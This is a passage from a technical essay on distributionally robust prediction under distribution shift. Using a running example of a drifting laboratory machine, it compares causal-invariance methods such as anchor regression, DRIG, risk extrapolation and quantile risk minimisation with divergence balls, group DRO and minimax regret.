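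The next table compares the assumptions on the same data, where median severity is x² for exposures from 2 to 5. The slope limit of 10 is the steepest slope in the training range.

| What takes the place of data | Median severity at 6 | Median severity at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The function is constant beyond the data (tree-based methods) | 25 | 25 |
| It continues in a straight line (NILE) | 35 | 75 |
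| It is quadratic everywhere | 36 | 100 |
| Its slope is never steeper than 10 | 15 to 35 | −25 to 75 |
| It is increasing, and noise of at most 1 enters first (engression) | 36 | Above 36 |

### Combinations that never occurred together

Test data can lie outside the support even if every covariate stays within its own range. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) considers training data in which only one covariate at a time is nonzero. For example, a laboratory may have tested many drugs individually and want to predict the effects of pairs. This is impossible without further assumptions. The product of two doses is zero in every single-drug experiment, so adding any multiple of it to the causal function leaves the fit to the training data unchanged.

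Their method, DExtrI, again assumes that noise enters before the nonlinearity. It models the outcome as a sum of separate effects of each covariate and interaction terms of the form

g(β₁X1 + β₂X2 + … + noise)

To see how noise can reveal an interaction, compare two models:

Y := exp(X1 + X2 + η)
Y := exp(X1) + exp(X2) − 1 + η

If either dose is zero, both models give the same median outcome. With both doses at 1, the medians are 7.4 and 4.4. Single-drug data can distinguish the models because the spread of outcomes grows with the dose in the first and stays constant in the second.

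Šola and colleagues prove that, for one class of such models, single-covariate data determine the outcome's distribution at every combination of values within the observed ranges. The class requires unbounded noise and an interaction part that increases with the noise, and g can't be a polynomial. Their neural network doesn't enforce all these conditions.

One test of DExtrI used a cancer-drug dataset, with 11,856 single-drug measurements for training and 358,560 measurements of combinations for testing. DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for a network that allows no interactions and 2.52 for an ordinary network. These errors are in units of the variance of the training outcomes, so even DExtrI's predictions were rather inaccurate. Another test involved predicting how well neural networks would perform when five of their settings changed together,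 based on 39 cases in which one setting changed at a time. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though its lead over engression was negligible on one of the seven.

On a second, much larger drug dataset, the network without interactions had the lowest error, 0.73 compared with 0.82 for DExtrI. Cross-validation on the single-drug measurements would be a poor way to choose a method, because every held-out case would also involve only one drug. Testing on a modest number of measured combinations would be better.

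## How does causal invariance fit into distributionally robust optimisation?

Decision-makers planned for the worst case over a set of distributions long before anyone built such sets from interventions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. They write the general problem as

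minimise over x: sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

Here x is the decision, Z is everything uncertain, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions to guard against. If x is a predictor f, Z is the pair (X, Y), and the loss is squared error, then 𝒫 is the set T and the quantity to minimise is the worst-case risk W(f).

The optimality theorem for the causal parents is therefore a result in distributionally robust optimisation, for ambiguity sets that come from interventions. Much of the field instead defines ambiguity sets using a distance between distributions, which leads to very different predictors in the running example.

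### Balls around the training distribution

A ball contains every distribution within some radius of the training distribution. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats two kinds as the canonical examples: balls based on divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and balls based on Wasserstein distances.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a test distribution from the training distribution is the average, over test cases, of the logarithm of the test density divided by the training density. It is infinite if the test distribution can produce values that the training distribution can't. The distributions in the ball can therefore differ from the training distribution only by making cases that were possible in training more or less common.

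The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping a pile of sand with the least effort. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with values that never occur in training.

Suppose all the noise in the running example is Gaussian, and we want a Kullback–Leibler ball just large enough to include the distribution from a laboratory machine whose drift has variance 8. The drift raises the variance of the noise in X2 from 1 to 9. Multiplying a Gaussian variance by k gives a divergence of (k − 1 − ln k)/2, so the radius must be about 2.9.

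A ball of this radius also contains distributions in which any other Gaussian quantity, including the error of any linear predictor, has nine times its original variance. No distribution in the ball raises the risk by a larger factor, so every linear predictor has a worst-case risk of nine times its training risk. This is 9 for predicting from X1 alone and 4.5 for ordinary regression. Changing the radius changes the factor but not the ranking, so ordinary regression is the minimax linear predictor for every Kullback–Leibler ball in this example.

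Among the distributions in the ball, the predictor based on the parent X1 does worst on one where the outcome's own noise has variance 9. That distribution represents a change in the illness, even though we enlarged the ball because of the machine.

According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020), analysts with a single training environment often apply the ball only to the covariates and hold the distribution of Y given all the covariates fixed. In the running example, ordinary regression then has a risk of 0.5 throughout the ball and is again minimax. But this ball leaves out the broken machine, which changes what a reading implies about the patient.

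For Wasserstein balls, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, restate a known formula. If an adversary can move the covariates by a mean squared distance of at most ρ but can't move the outcomes, the worst-case risk of a linear predictor bᵀX is

(√R(b) + √ρ·‖b‖)²

where R(b) is the training risk and ‖b‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. The penalty treats a weight on exposure and a weight on the laboratory reading alike. The length is 1 for X1 alone and about 0.71 for ordinary regression, which also has the lower training risk, so ordinary regression has the lower worst-case risk for every ρ. Once ρ reaches 2.5, the minimax linear predictor ignores both covariates and predicts zero for everyone.

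### Measurement error gives ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the training error, usually to prevent overfitting. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that it is also minimax for a shift in which each covariate Xₖ is measured with an additional error ξₖ in the test environment. These errors have mean zero and are independent of each other and of X and Y.

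1. The prediction is bᵀ(X + ξ), so its error is (Y − bᵀX) − bᵀξ.
2. Squaring and averaging this gives E[(Y − bᵀX)²] + E[(bᵀξ)²]. The cross term is zero because ξ has mean zero and is independent of X and Y.
3. The measurement errors are independent of each other, so E[(bᵀξ)²] is the sum of bₖ²·E[ξₖ²] over the covariates.
4. If each E[ξₖ²] can be at most γ, the worst-case risk is E[(Y − bᵀX)²] + γ·Σbₖ².

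The last expression is the ridge objective. Li and colleagues derive the same penalty from a Wasserstein ball by also requiring each case's displacement to average zero. The adversary can then scatter copies of a patient around the original position, but can't push them all in the direction that increases the error. The constraint lowers the worst-case risk to R(b) + ρ‖b‖².

In the running example, ridge regression with γ = 1 puts a weight of 0.29 on exposure, the parent, and 0.43 on the reading, the child. For a machine drift of variance 1, the minimax weights are 0.67 on exposure and 0.33 on the reading.

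The difference comes from X1, the exposure. Measurement error in the laboratory reading is the same thing as drift, since nothing else in the model depends on the reading. But a real increase in a patient's exposure also raises severity and the reading, while a mistake in the exposure record affects neither. The causal results assume that the recorded exposure is the real one. If the records may become less reliable, using X1 alone is no longer safe.

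The next table gives the minimax linear predictor for each kind of set. Every set except the first contains a machine drift of variance 8.

| Set of test distributions | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk using X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Wasserstein ball for the covariates, ρ = 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14.7 |
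| Measurement error of variance up to 8 in each covariate | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.56 | 9 |
| Machine drift of variance up to 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All interventions on X1 and X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row extends beyond linear models. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) connects the robust problem to a nonlinear causal function when the set contains interventions of any strength on every variable except Y.

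### Distance from the training data is a poor guide to harm

The next table shows how far several changes take the running example from its training distribution, and what they do to the parent predictor.

| Change | Kullback–Leibler divergence from training | Risk using X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| The machine prints zero for everyone | Infinite | 1 |
| The machine adds 10 to every reading | 50 | 1 |
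| The machine drifts with variance 8 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Severity rises by 1 at every exposure | 0.5 | 2 |
| The variance of the outcome's noise doubles | 0.15 | 2 |

Each change alters one equation, and the divergence is the average divergence between the new version of that equation and the old one. It depends on how much the equation changes, but not on which equation changes. A ball that includes a change to the machine therefore also includes changes of the same size to the illness, even if we have good reason to think only the machine will change. The risk of using X1 alone depends only on the equation for Y.

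Wasserstein distances have the same problem. Kuhn and colleagues give the Gelbrich bound, which implies that the usual squared-cost Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means. If a machine prints a million for every patient, the resulting distribution is therefore at least a million units from the training distribution. A ball large enough to include it would contain almost anything, yet the parent predictor's risk under this intervention is still 1.

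The main reason to describe shifts as interventions is that the resulting predictors can work well even in environments far from the training distribution in any commonly used metric, a point made by Christiansen and colleagues. In *Causality-oriented robustness*, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) add that a ball around the training distribution wide enough to include one distant environment also includes many more distributions than necessary. Optimising for the worst case over that ball can therefore make predictions too conservative, especially with many covariates.

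Balls are better suited to sampling error. If the predictor will be used on patients from the same source as the training data, the only uncertainty about their distribution comes from the finite sample. The analyst can then shrink the radius as more data arrive, and Kuhn and colleagues explain that the robust problem eventually becomes ordinary risk minimisation. But the analyst can't learn from one hospital's patients, however many there are, whether somebody will break the machine in another hospital.

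### Mixtures of observed groups

An analyst with data from several environments can use them to build the uncertainty set. In group distributionally robust optimisation, this set contains all mixtures of the training environments. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in its environments, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single environment. The method therefore minimises the largest risk among the training environments.

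Suppose the training data come from two equally large hospitals. The machine in hospital A doesn't drift, and the one in hospital B has drift with mean zero and variance 8. Any predictor that uses X2 has a higher risk in hospital B, so group optimisation gives the minimax predictor for that hospital, with a weight of 0.1 on X2. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X2 a weight of 0.17, because the average drift variance is 4.

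The method therefore protects only against drift no larger than the largest in training. Shen and colleagues prove this more generally for linear models in which one environment has the strongest shifts in every direction. If no environment does, it isn't clear which shifts the method protects against.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes another difficulty with large neural networks, which can fit their training data perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss does not help, and the poor performance on some groups appears only on new data. Combining this method with stronger regularisation or early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks.

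### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues enlarge the set of mixtures by allowing negative weights. For each predictor, their method takes the largest value of

Σ λₑRₑ, where the weights λₑ add up to one and none is below λ_min

With λ_min = 0, this is group optimisation. If λ_min is negative, the worst environment gets a weight above one and the others get negative weights.

With the two hospitals and λ_min = −1, the method minimises 2·R_B − R_A. The risk of any linear predictor increases linearly with the drift variance, so this expression equals the predictor's risk at a variance of 16, twice the largest in training. The weight on X2 falls to 0.056. As λ_min goes to minus infinity, the method requires equal risks in both hospitals, and the weight goes to zero.

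The extrapolated environment may not be a real distribution. Readings very close to the true severity are three times as common in hospital A as in hospital B, so doubling B's distribution and subtracting A's gives them a negative probability. Krueger and colleagues call this a quasiprobability distribution. This isn't a problem here, because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on means, variances and covariances, and the extrapolated environment has the same ones as a real machine with a drift variance of 16.

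In practice they prefer a version that minimises the sum of the training risks plus β times their variance, which they found simpler, more stable and more effective.

They also prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if, for every covariate, the training data include three environments that set it to different values. In the running example, setting X2 to a adds b²a² to the risk of a predictor with weight b on X2. Setting X2 to −1 or 1 adds the same amount whatever b is, but if the risk is also the same at 2, b must be zero. Interventions on X1 are also needed, because always predicting zero has the same risk under every intervention on X2.

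A test with coloured digits illustrates the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. The label depended on a digit's shape, but the digit's colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment it matched only 10% of the time, and no mixture of the training environments comes close to this. Group optimisation was right in 22% of test cases, ordinary training in 17%, and the variance version of risk extrapolation in 69%. The best possible result from shape alone was 75%. The test was favourable because the settings came from earlier work on the same task and some results relied on tuning with test data. On three other image collections, the variance version and ordinary training were within one percentage point of each other.

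Equal risk is the wrong goal if the outcome is inherently harder to predict in some environments. Suppose both hospitals have perfectly calibrated machines, but the variance of the outcome's noise is 1 in one and 4 in the other. Using X1 alone gives risks of 1 and 4, while using X2 alone gives a risk of 1 in both, so a method that requires equal risks will choose X2, the laboratory reading. That choice is sensible if the outcome's noise may keep growing, but dangerous if the machine might drift later. In simulations where the noise differed between environments, Krueger and colleagues found that their method did badly and invariant risk minimisation did well.

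### DRIG

Shen and colleagues propose a related method with an exact guarantee for linear models. They call it DRIG, for "Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients". It minimises

R_min + γ·Σ ωₑ(Rₑ − R_min)

where R_min is the predictor's lowest risk in any training environment and the weights ωₑ add up to one. With γ = 0, the method is least squares on the least disturbed environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values extrapolate beyond the training data.

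For the two hospitals with different machines, the objective equals the risk at a drift variance of 4γ. DRIG with γ = 4 therefore gives the same predictor as risk extrapolation with λ_min = −1.

Anchor regression can't extrapolate here, because its penalty uses only the average error in each hospital. The drift has mean zero, so those averages don't differ, and every value of γ gives the pooled regression. DRIG compares mean squared errors, which depend on the variance as well as the mean. If the environments differ only in their means and one of them has no shift, the two methods have the same objective.

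| Method | Weight on X2 | Largest drift variance for which it is minimax | Risk without drift | Risk at a drift variance of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on hospital A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Pooled least squares, or anchor regression with any γ | 0.17 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| Group optimisation | 0.1 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| DRIG with γ = 4, or risk extrapolation with λ_min = −1 | 0.056 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
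| Parent predictor | 0 | No limit | 1 | 1 |

To state the guarantee, let Sₑ be the matrix of mean squares and products of all the noise terms in environment e, including the outcome's. Shen and colleagues assume that there is a reference environment, numbered 0, whose noise has the smallest mean square in every direction. By their Theorem 3, DRIG is then minimax among linear predictors over all test environments whose noise v satisfies

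E[(uᵀv)²] ≤ uᵀ(S₀ + γ·Σ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀))u for every vector u

The proof is nearly the same as for anchor regression. The prediction error is again qᵀv for some vector q. Replacing u with q gives the largest possible risk, R₀ + γ·Σ ωₑ(Rₑ − R₀), which is the DRIG objective.

The set is wide in directions where the training environments differ and narrow in the others. With two training environments, anchor regression protects only against shifts within a two-dimensional space, however many variables there are. DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment adds independent noise to every variable.

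As γ grows, DRIG approaches the causal function if the training interventions move the covariates in every direction and don't affect the outcome or the hidden variables directly (Theorem 4). If the hospitals differ only in the variance of the outcome's noise, DRIG ends up using X2 alone, like risk extrapolation. As with anchor regression, the guarantee then covers shifts of the outcome, but the coefficients are not causal.

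The guarantee also depends on linearity. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) pursues the same kind of robustness for nonlinear models.

### Does the analyst learn the set or assume it?

One could object that defining the set of distributions by interventions only replaces one assumption with another. An analyst who chooses a ball assumes a distance and a radius, and one who chooses all interventions on X1 and X2 assumes that the equation for Y will not change. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reply that the analyst can learn the set from differences between the training environments instead of specifying it in advance.

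I think this answers half of the objection. The two hospitals show that machines drift, which suggests a direction for future shifts, but they don't show how large the drift could become. The same data are compatible with γ = 1, γ = 4 or an infinite γ, and each is right for a different future. Shen and colleagues accept that without test data the user has to choose γ from knowledge of the field, much as users of other robust methods have to choose a radius. Bühlmann suggests leaving out one environment at a time as an alternative, but this only shows how much protection the past environments would have required.

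Data from the new environment can help estimate the size of the shift. Suppose the readings in a third hospital have a variance of 19 instead of 3, while exposure looks the same. If the machine caused the increase, its drift has variance 16 and the right choice is γ = 4. Shen and colleagues develop a version of DRIG that adjusts γ to the test environment in a similar way, and another that uses a few labelled cases to set different strengths for different directions.

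But the readings would also have a variance of 19 if the outcome's noise had risen from 1 to 17, and unlabelled data again can't distinguish the two explanations. If the illness has changed, we have estimated the size of the wrong set.

Mistakes about direction can also increase prediction error more. Planning for too much drift adds a limited amount of error, but using X1 alone when severity shifts can increase the error without limit.

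## Should the criterion be the worst case, the average or a quantile?

If most laboratory machines are stable and a few drift badly, a predictor that guards against the few is less accurate on the rest. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the drifting machines are and on how we summarize the risks in different hospitals as a single number, such as the worst case, the average or a quantile.

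### Three kinds of hospital

Suppose the variance of the drift in the laboratory reading is 0 in 50% of hospitals, 2 in 40% and 98 in the remaining 10%. At a drift variance of V, the predictor X1 + w·(X2 − X1) has a risk of

1 − 2w + (2 + V)w²

We could choose w to minimise any of the following:

- the average risk over hospitals;
- the 90% quantile, which is the smallest number that the risk doesn't exceed in at least 90% of hospitals;
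- the largest regret, or gap between a predictor's risk in a hospital and the lowest risk possible there;
- the largest risk.

| Criterion | Drift variance it plans for | Weight on X2 | Risk at V = 0 | Risk at V = 2 | Risk at V = 98 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 1.29 |
| Average | 10.6 | 0.079 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.47 | 0.92 |
| Largest regret | 12.1 | 0.071 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
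| Worst case | 98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| None (X1 alone) | No limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the best predictor under each criterion is the minimax predictor for a single drift variance. The risk increases linearly with V, so the average risk is the risk at the average variance, 10.6. The 90% quantile is the risk at V = 2, so the best predictor by that criterion is the minimax predictor for the mildest 90% of hospitals. This reduction to a single variance depends on there being only one kind of drift, because with several kinds, different predictors can perform worst at different hospitals.

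The quantile predictor does very well in nine out of ten hospitals and very badly in the tenth, where its risk is 6.75. Its average risk is higher than the parent predictor's. It is also sensitive to the share of bad hospitals. If they made up 11% instead of 10%, the 90% quantile would be the risk at V = 98, and the best weight for the quantile would drop from 0.25 to 0.01. The best weight for the average would fall only from 0.079 to 0.074.

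A compromise is to minimise the average risk across a given share of the worst-affected hospitals. This average is called the superquantile or conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst half of hospitals, the best weight is 0.043, and for the worst tenth it is 0.01, the same as for the worst case.

### When does the parent predictor win on average?

The parent predictor has the highest average risk in the table apart from the quantile predictor. But this comparison assumes that the analyst knows how common each kind of hospital is. An analyst who pools data from a few hospitals and runs an ordinary regression may do worse on average than one who uses only the parents.

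Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove such a result as their Proposition 2. They let the strength of the child's response vary between environments, which in the running example means

X2 := γY + n

where each hospital draws its own γ independently from the same distribution, and nothing else differs. If γ has mean zero and variance Σ², pooled regression never has a lower average risk over new hospitals than the parent predictor.

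The proof takes a few lines. The error of any predictor a·X1 + b·X2 is (Y − a·X1) − bn − bγY. If we square it and average over new hospitals, the cross terms containing γ disappear because γ averages zero. What is left is

E[(Y − a·X1)²] + b² + b²Σ²·E[Y²]

The first term is at least 1, and the other two can only add to it.

For example, let γ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose the training data come from two hospitals. Half the time, their values of γ have opposite signs, so the correlations cancel and pooled regression uses X1 alone. Otherwise the signs agree, and pooled regression gives X2 a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Its risk is then 0.5 in new hospitals with the same sign and 3.5 in those with the opposite sign, which averages to 2. With many training hospitals, the average of γ in the data approaches zero, so pooled regression drops X2 and ties with the parent predictor. In this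 setting, the parent predictor's average-case advantage comes from the small number of training hospitals.

If γ has a non-zero mean μ, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that the parent predictor still wins for a given set of training hospitals once Σ² is large enough. Suppose μ = 1 and every training hospital happens to have γ = 1. Pooled regression is then 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, and its average risk in new hospitals is 0.5 + 0.5Σ², which exceeds 1 when Σ² is above 1. But an analyst who knew the distribution of γ could always do better than the parent predictor, because the best linear predictor has an average risk of

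1 − μ²/(1 + μ² + 2Σ²)

At μ = 1 and Σ² = 1, this is 0.75. Pooled regression approaches the same value as the number of training hospitals grows.

The proposition makes the causal parents optimal on average only when the relation between the outcome and its effects is as likely to be positive as negative, or when the training environments give a misleading picture of how much that relation varies. On a dataset of school results, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found no difference between their invariant method and pooling, which they attribute to the schools being too similar.

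### Minimax regret

A predictor can have a high risk in an environment because it is badly suited to that environment or because the outcome is hard for any predictor to predict there. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret to separate the two cases.

In the running example, the regret at a drift variance of V is

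(2 + V)·(w − 1/(2 + V))²

If V can be anything from 0 to 8, the regret is largest at one of the two ends. Setting the regret equal at both ends gives w = 1/√(2 × 10), or about 0.224. This is the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.1, the best weights at V = 0 and V = 8.

| Weight on X2 | Risk at V = 0 | Risk at V = 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (minimax risk) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.224 (minimax regret) | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
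| 0 (X1 alone) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Minimax regret gives a more accurate predictor when the machine is well calibrated, but its risk at V = 8 is slightly higher than the parent predictor's. This can't happen with minimax risk if the analyst has assumed the right set of interventions.

Minimax risk and minimax regret agree if the drift has no upper limit. Any nonzero weight on X2 then has unlimited regret, while the parent predictor's regret never exceeds 0.5. As the limit rises, the minimax-regret weight approaches zero much more slowly than the minimax-risk weight. When the largest variance is 98, the weight is 0.07 for minimax regret and 0.01 for minimax risk.

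Unpredictable noise makes a larger difference. Suppose doctors in the hospitals with calibrated machines record severity carelessly, which adds an unpredictable error of variance 1 to the recorded outcome. Every predictor's risk there rises by 1. Those hospitals now have the higher risk unless w is large, so the minimax-risk weight rises from 0.1 to 0.354. The predictor becomes more exposed to drifting machines because of an unrelated error that no predictor can reduce. The minimax-regret weight stays at 0.224 because the recording error also raises the best achievable risk by 1.

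Agarwal and Zhang use an even simpler example to prove that this can happen. One distribution always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The analyst must estimate the mean as either 0.3 or 0.6. The risks are as follows.

| Estimate | Always 0.1 | 0 or 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax risk selects 0.6, a poor estimate for the first distribution, to gain 0.03 on the second, where most of the error is unavoidable.

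Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimizing the largest regret leads to the worse choice. Three predictors have risks of 0, 0.5 and just over 0.5 in one environment, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in another. Because the first predictor has zero risk in the first environment, the other two have regrets of about 0.5 there. The second predictor's largest regret is slightly smaller than the third's, so minimax regret selects the second even though its risk in the second environment is 0.9. Minimax risk selects the third, which they call arguably the right choice. An unusually low benchmark in one environment, perhaps the result of overfitting, can therefore determine which predictor minimax regret selects.

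Estimating the benchmarks requires knowing what each possible test environment looks like. Agarwal and Zhang assume that every test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution in which no case becomes more than B times as common. With n training cases, their method's largest regret then exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount proportional to B/√n, or to B/n for squared error and a convex class of predictors. The assumption excludes many interventions. If the training data come only from calibrated machines, no finite B allows even a drift of variance 8, because the drift makes very large discrepancies between reading and severity arbitrarily more common.

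### Anchor regression as a quantile method

Anchor regression's main guarantee concerns bounded shifts, but for Gaussian data each γ also corresponds to a quantile of the risk across environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this correspondence without assuming a causal model.

To see why, take the confounded example again, X := A + H + noise and Y := X + 2H + noise, but let the anchor A be Gaussian with variance one. For a slope of 1 + d, the risk at a particular value of A is

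5 − 4d + (2 + A²)d²

The risk depends on the environment only through A², which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If γ is the 90% quantile of that distribution, the 90% quantile of the risk is 5 − 4d + (2 + γ)d², which is the anchor regression objective.

| Share of environments | γ | Best slope | Risk not exceeded in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.81 | 3.37 |
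| 68% | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.42 | 4.15 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 1.23 | 4.54 |
| 99.99% | 15.1 | 1.12 | 4.77 |

Ordinary least squares, with γ = 1, minimises the 68% quantile. As the quantile approaches 100%, the optimal slope approaches the causal slope of 1, because a Gaussian anchor can produce arbitrarily large shifts.

The correspondence depends on the Gaussian distribution. If A is always −1 or 1, as in the original version of the example, every environment has a shift of size 1. All quantiles of the risk are then equal, and least squares minimises them all.

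These quantiles are taken over environments, whereas Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, study quantiles of the outcome itself, such as the severity that 90% of patients with a given exposure don't exceed. They prove a matching worst-case result for coefficients that give the same conditional quantile in every environment.

### Quantile risk minimisation

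*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposes minimizing a quantile of the risk across environments, for any kind of model. They argue that good average performance can hide failures in many environments, and that worst-case methods prepare for unlikely events. Their method assumes that training and test environments are drawn independently from one distribution. The analyst picks a probability α, and the method looks for the predictor that minimizes the level its risk stays below with probability α in a new environment.

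The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the predictor's risk in each training environment.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these risks, either a single Gaussian or a sum of small bell curves centred on them.
3. Read off the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Adjust the predictor to lower that quantile.

The smoothing in step 2 matters most when α is close to one. It gives the estimated distribution a tail beyond the largest training risk, where the distribution would otherwise end, so the algorithm accounts for environments worse than any in the data.

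With a Gaussian fit, the quantile is

mean of the risks + z·(standard deviation of the risks)

where z is the α-quantile of a standard Gaussian. As α approaches one, z grows without limit, and any difference in risk between the training environments becomes too expensive. In the running example, the parent predictor has a risk of 1 everywhere, so its objective is always 1. The best predictor's objective can't be higher, which means that its standard deviation is at most 1/z and goes to zero. In the limit, the method finds the lowest risk that is equal in all the training environments.

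Eastwood and colleagues show when this leads to the causal coefficients (Theorem 4.4). The outcome must be a linear function of the observed covariates plus noise, the loss must be squared error, and the causal predictor must have the same risk in every environment. The training environments must also differ enough that no other linear predictor has the same risk in all of them, with that risk at or below the causal predictor's. They need not include interventions on every covariate. In the running example, two hospitals with different amounts of drift are enough, as they were for risk extrapolation.

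This causal limit arises because the fitted distribution has no upper end, so the algorithm's weight goes to zero even when the quantile criterion itself has a different limit. If the true drift variance V never exceeds 98, the true 100% quantile is the worst case at V = 98, where the optimal weight is 0.01.

When α is very close to one, we can also no longer read it as the chance that a predictor will work in the next environment. If one hospital has no drift and another has a drift variance of 8, the Gaussian version gives X2 a weight of 0.17 at α = 50%, 0.075 at 90% and 0.052 at 99%. Reducing the weight to 0.01 requires 1 − α to be below 10⁻⁶¹. In a test on coloured digits, Eastwood and colleagues tried values of 1 − α between e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The method classified 71.4% of test cases correctly, about the same as risk extrapolation, but they chose the settings with data from the test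 environment.

At moderate α, the evidence fits the theory better. In a simulation with the running example's graph and 1,000 environments, training at a given α gave the lowest risk at the corresponding true quantile, and the coefficients moved towards the causal ones as α rose. With fewer environments, the estimated quantiles were less accurate. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true quantiles, but only as both the number of environments and the number of cases in each grow.

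They also trained models to recognise animals in pictures from 243 camera traps and tested them on 48 others. The 90% quantile of the loss was 2.73 with ordinary training and 1.81 with α = 0.9. The average loss also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98, which the choice of criterion alone can't explain. They suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras weren't random draws from the same distribution. In a second test, on molecules, the largest loss in any environment fell from 16.0 to 7.2 with α = 0.99, while the average rose from 0.051 to 0.053. Those environments had an average of only 3.6 molecules each, so chance differences in which molecules each contained may explain much of the variation between them.

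### Protecting against rare shifts

A quantile criterion ignores rare high-risk environments if its level is set below the point where they begin, while a worst-case criterion may give them too much influence. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the risk over a chosen fraction of the worst environments, is less abrupt because it accounts for how large the rare risks are. Eastwood and colleagues derive its robust interpretation, in which the average risk over the worst tenth of environments equals the largest average risk that can result from reweighting the environments so that none becomes more than ten times as common.

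Londschien's CVaR anchor regression, designed to cover rare shifts, applies this tail average only to the anchor penalty, which is the square of the average error in each environment. It still uses an ordinary average for the variance of the errors.

The earlier example of the bedside device, X3 := Y + k, shows what this achieves. In 90% of hospitals, the laboratory machine reads one unit too high or too low. In the other 10%, the bedside device reads three units too high or too low. High and low errors are equally common for each device, and the mean squared offset across all hospitals is 0.9 for both.

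| Method | Weight on laboratory reading | Weight on bedside reading | Risk in common hospitals | Risk in rare hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CVaR anchor regression, worst 10%, γ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| X1 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary anchor regression uses only the mean squared offsets, so it treats the two devices alike. Its risk in the rare hospitals is at least 0.73 for every γ. The CVaR version relies less on the bedside device because that device has larger errors when it fails.

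Minimising the largest risk over the training hospitals would give the same weights here, because the noise is the same everywhere. If a third group of hospitals has no offsets but careless records, with recording errors of variance 1, its risk can't fall below 1.33. Minimising the largest risk then gives both readings a weight of one third, the best choice for that group, and raises the risk in the hospitals with bad bedside devices to 1.33. CVaR anchor regression keeps its weights of 0.34 and 0.11, because careless recording adds variance but doesn't shift the average error. In a similar example from Londschien, where one group of environments has noisier covariates, applying CVaR to the total risks does worse than ordinary anchor regression. Subtracting each environment's best achievable risk, as minimax regret does, wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the effect of noisy covariates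 depends on how much weight the predictor gives them.

Like ordinary anchor regression, the method reduces to pooled least squares when the drift averages zero in every hospital, as in the first example of this section.

Concentrating on a small fraction of the data also makes the estimates less certain. In Londschien's simulations of three models, using a smaller fraction lowered both the typical risk and its 90th percentile once there were at least 1,000 observations. With less data, it could increase the risk in one of the three. When models trained on New York taxi fares from July 2019 were tested on fares from April 2020, reducing both γ and the fraction lowered the average risk in the worst tenth of pickup zones and left the overall average about the same.

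### What does the analyst need to know?

Each criterion depends on a different fact about future environments. For the drifting laboratory machines, these are as follows.

| Criterion | What the analyst needs to know | When the parent predictor is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean drift variance | The mean is infinite |
| 90% quantile | The variance that 10% of hospitals exceed | Never, if every hospital's drift is finite |
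| Largest regret | The smallest and largest variance | There is no upper limit |
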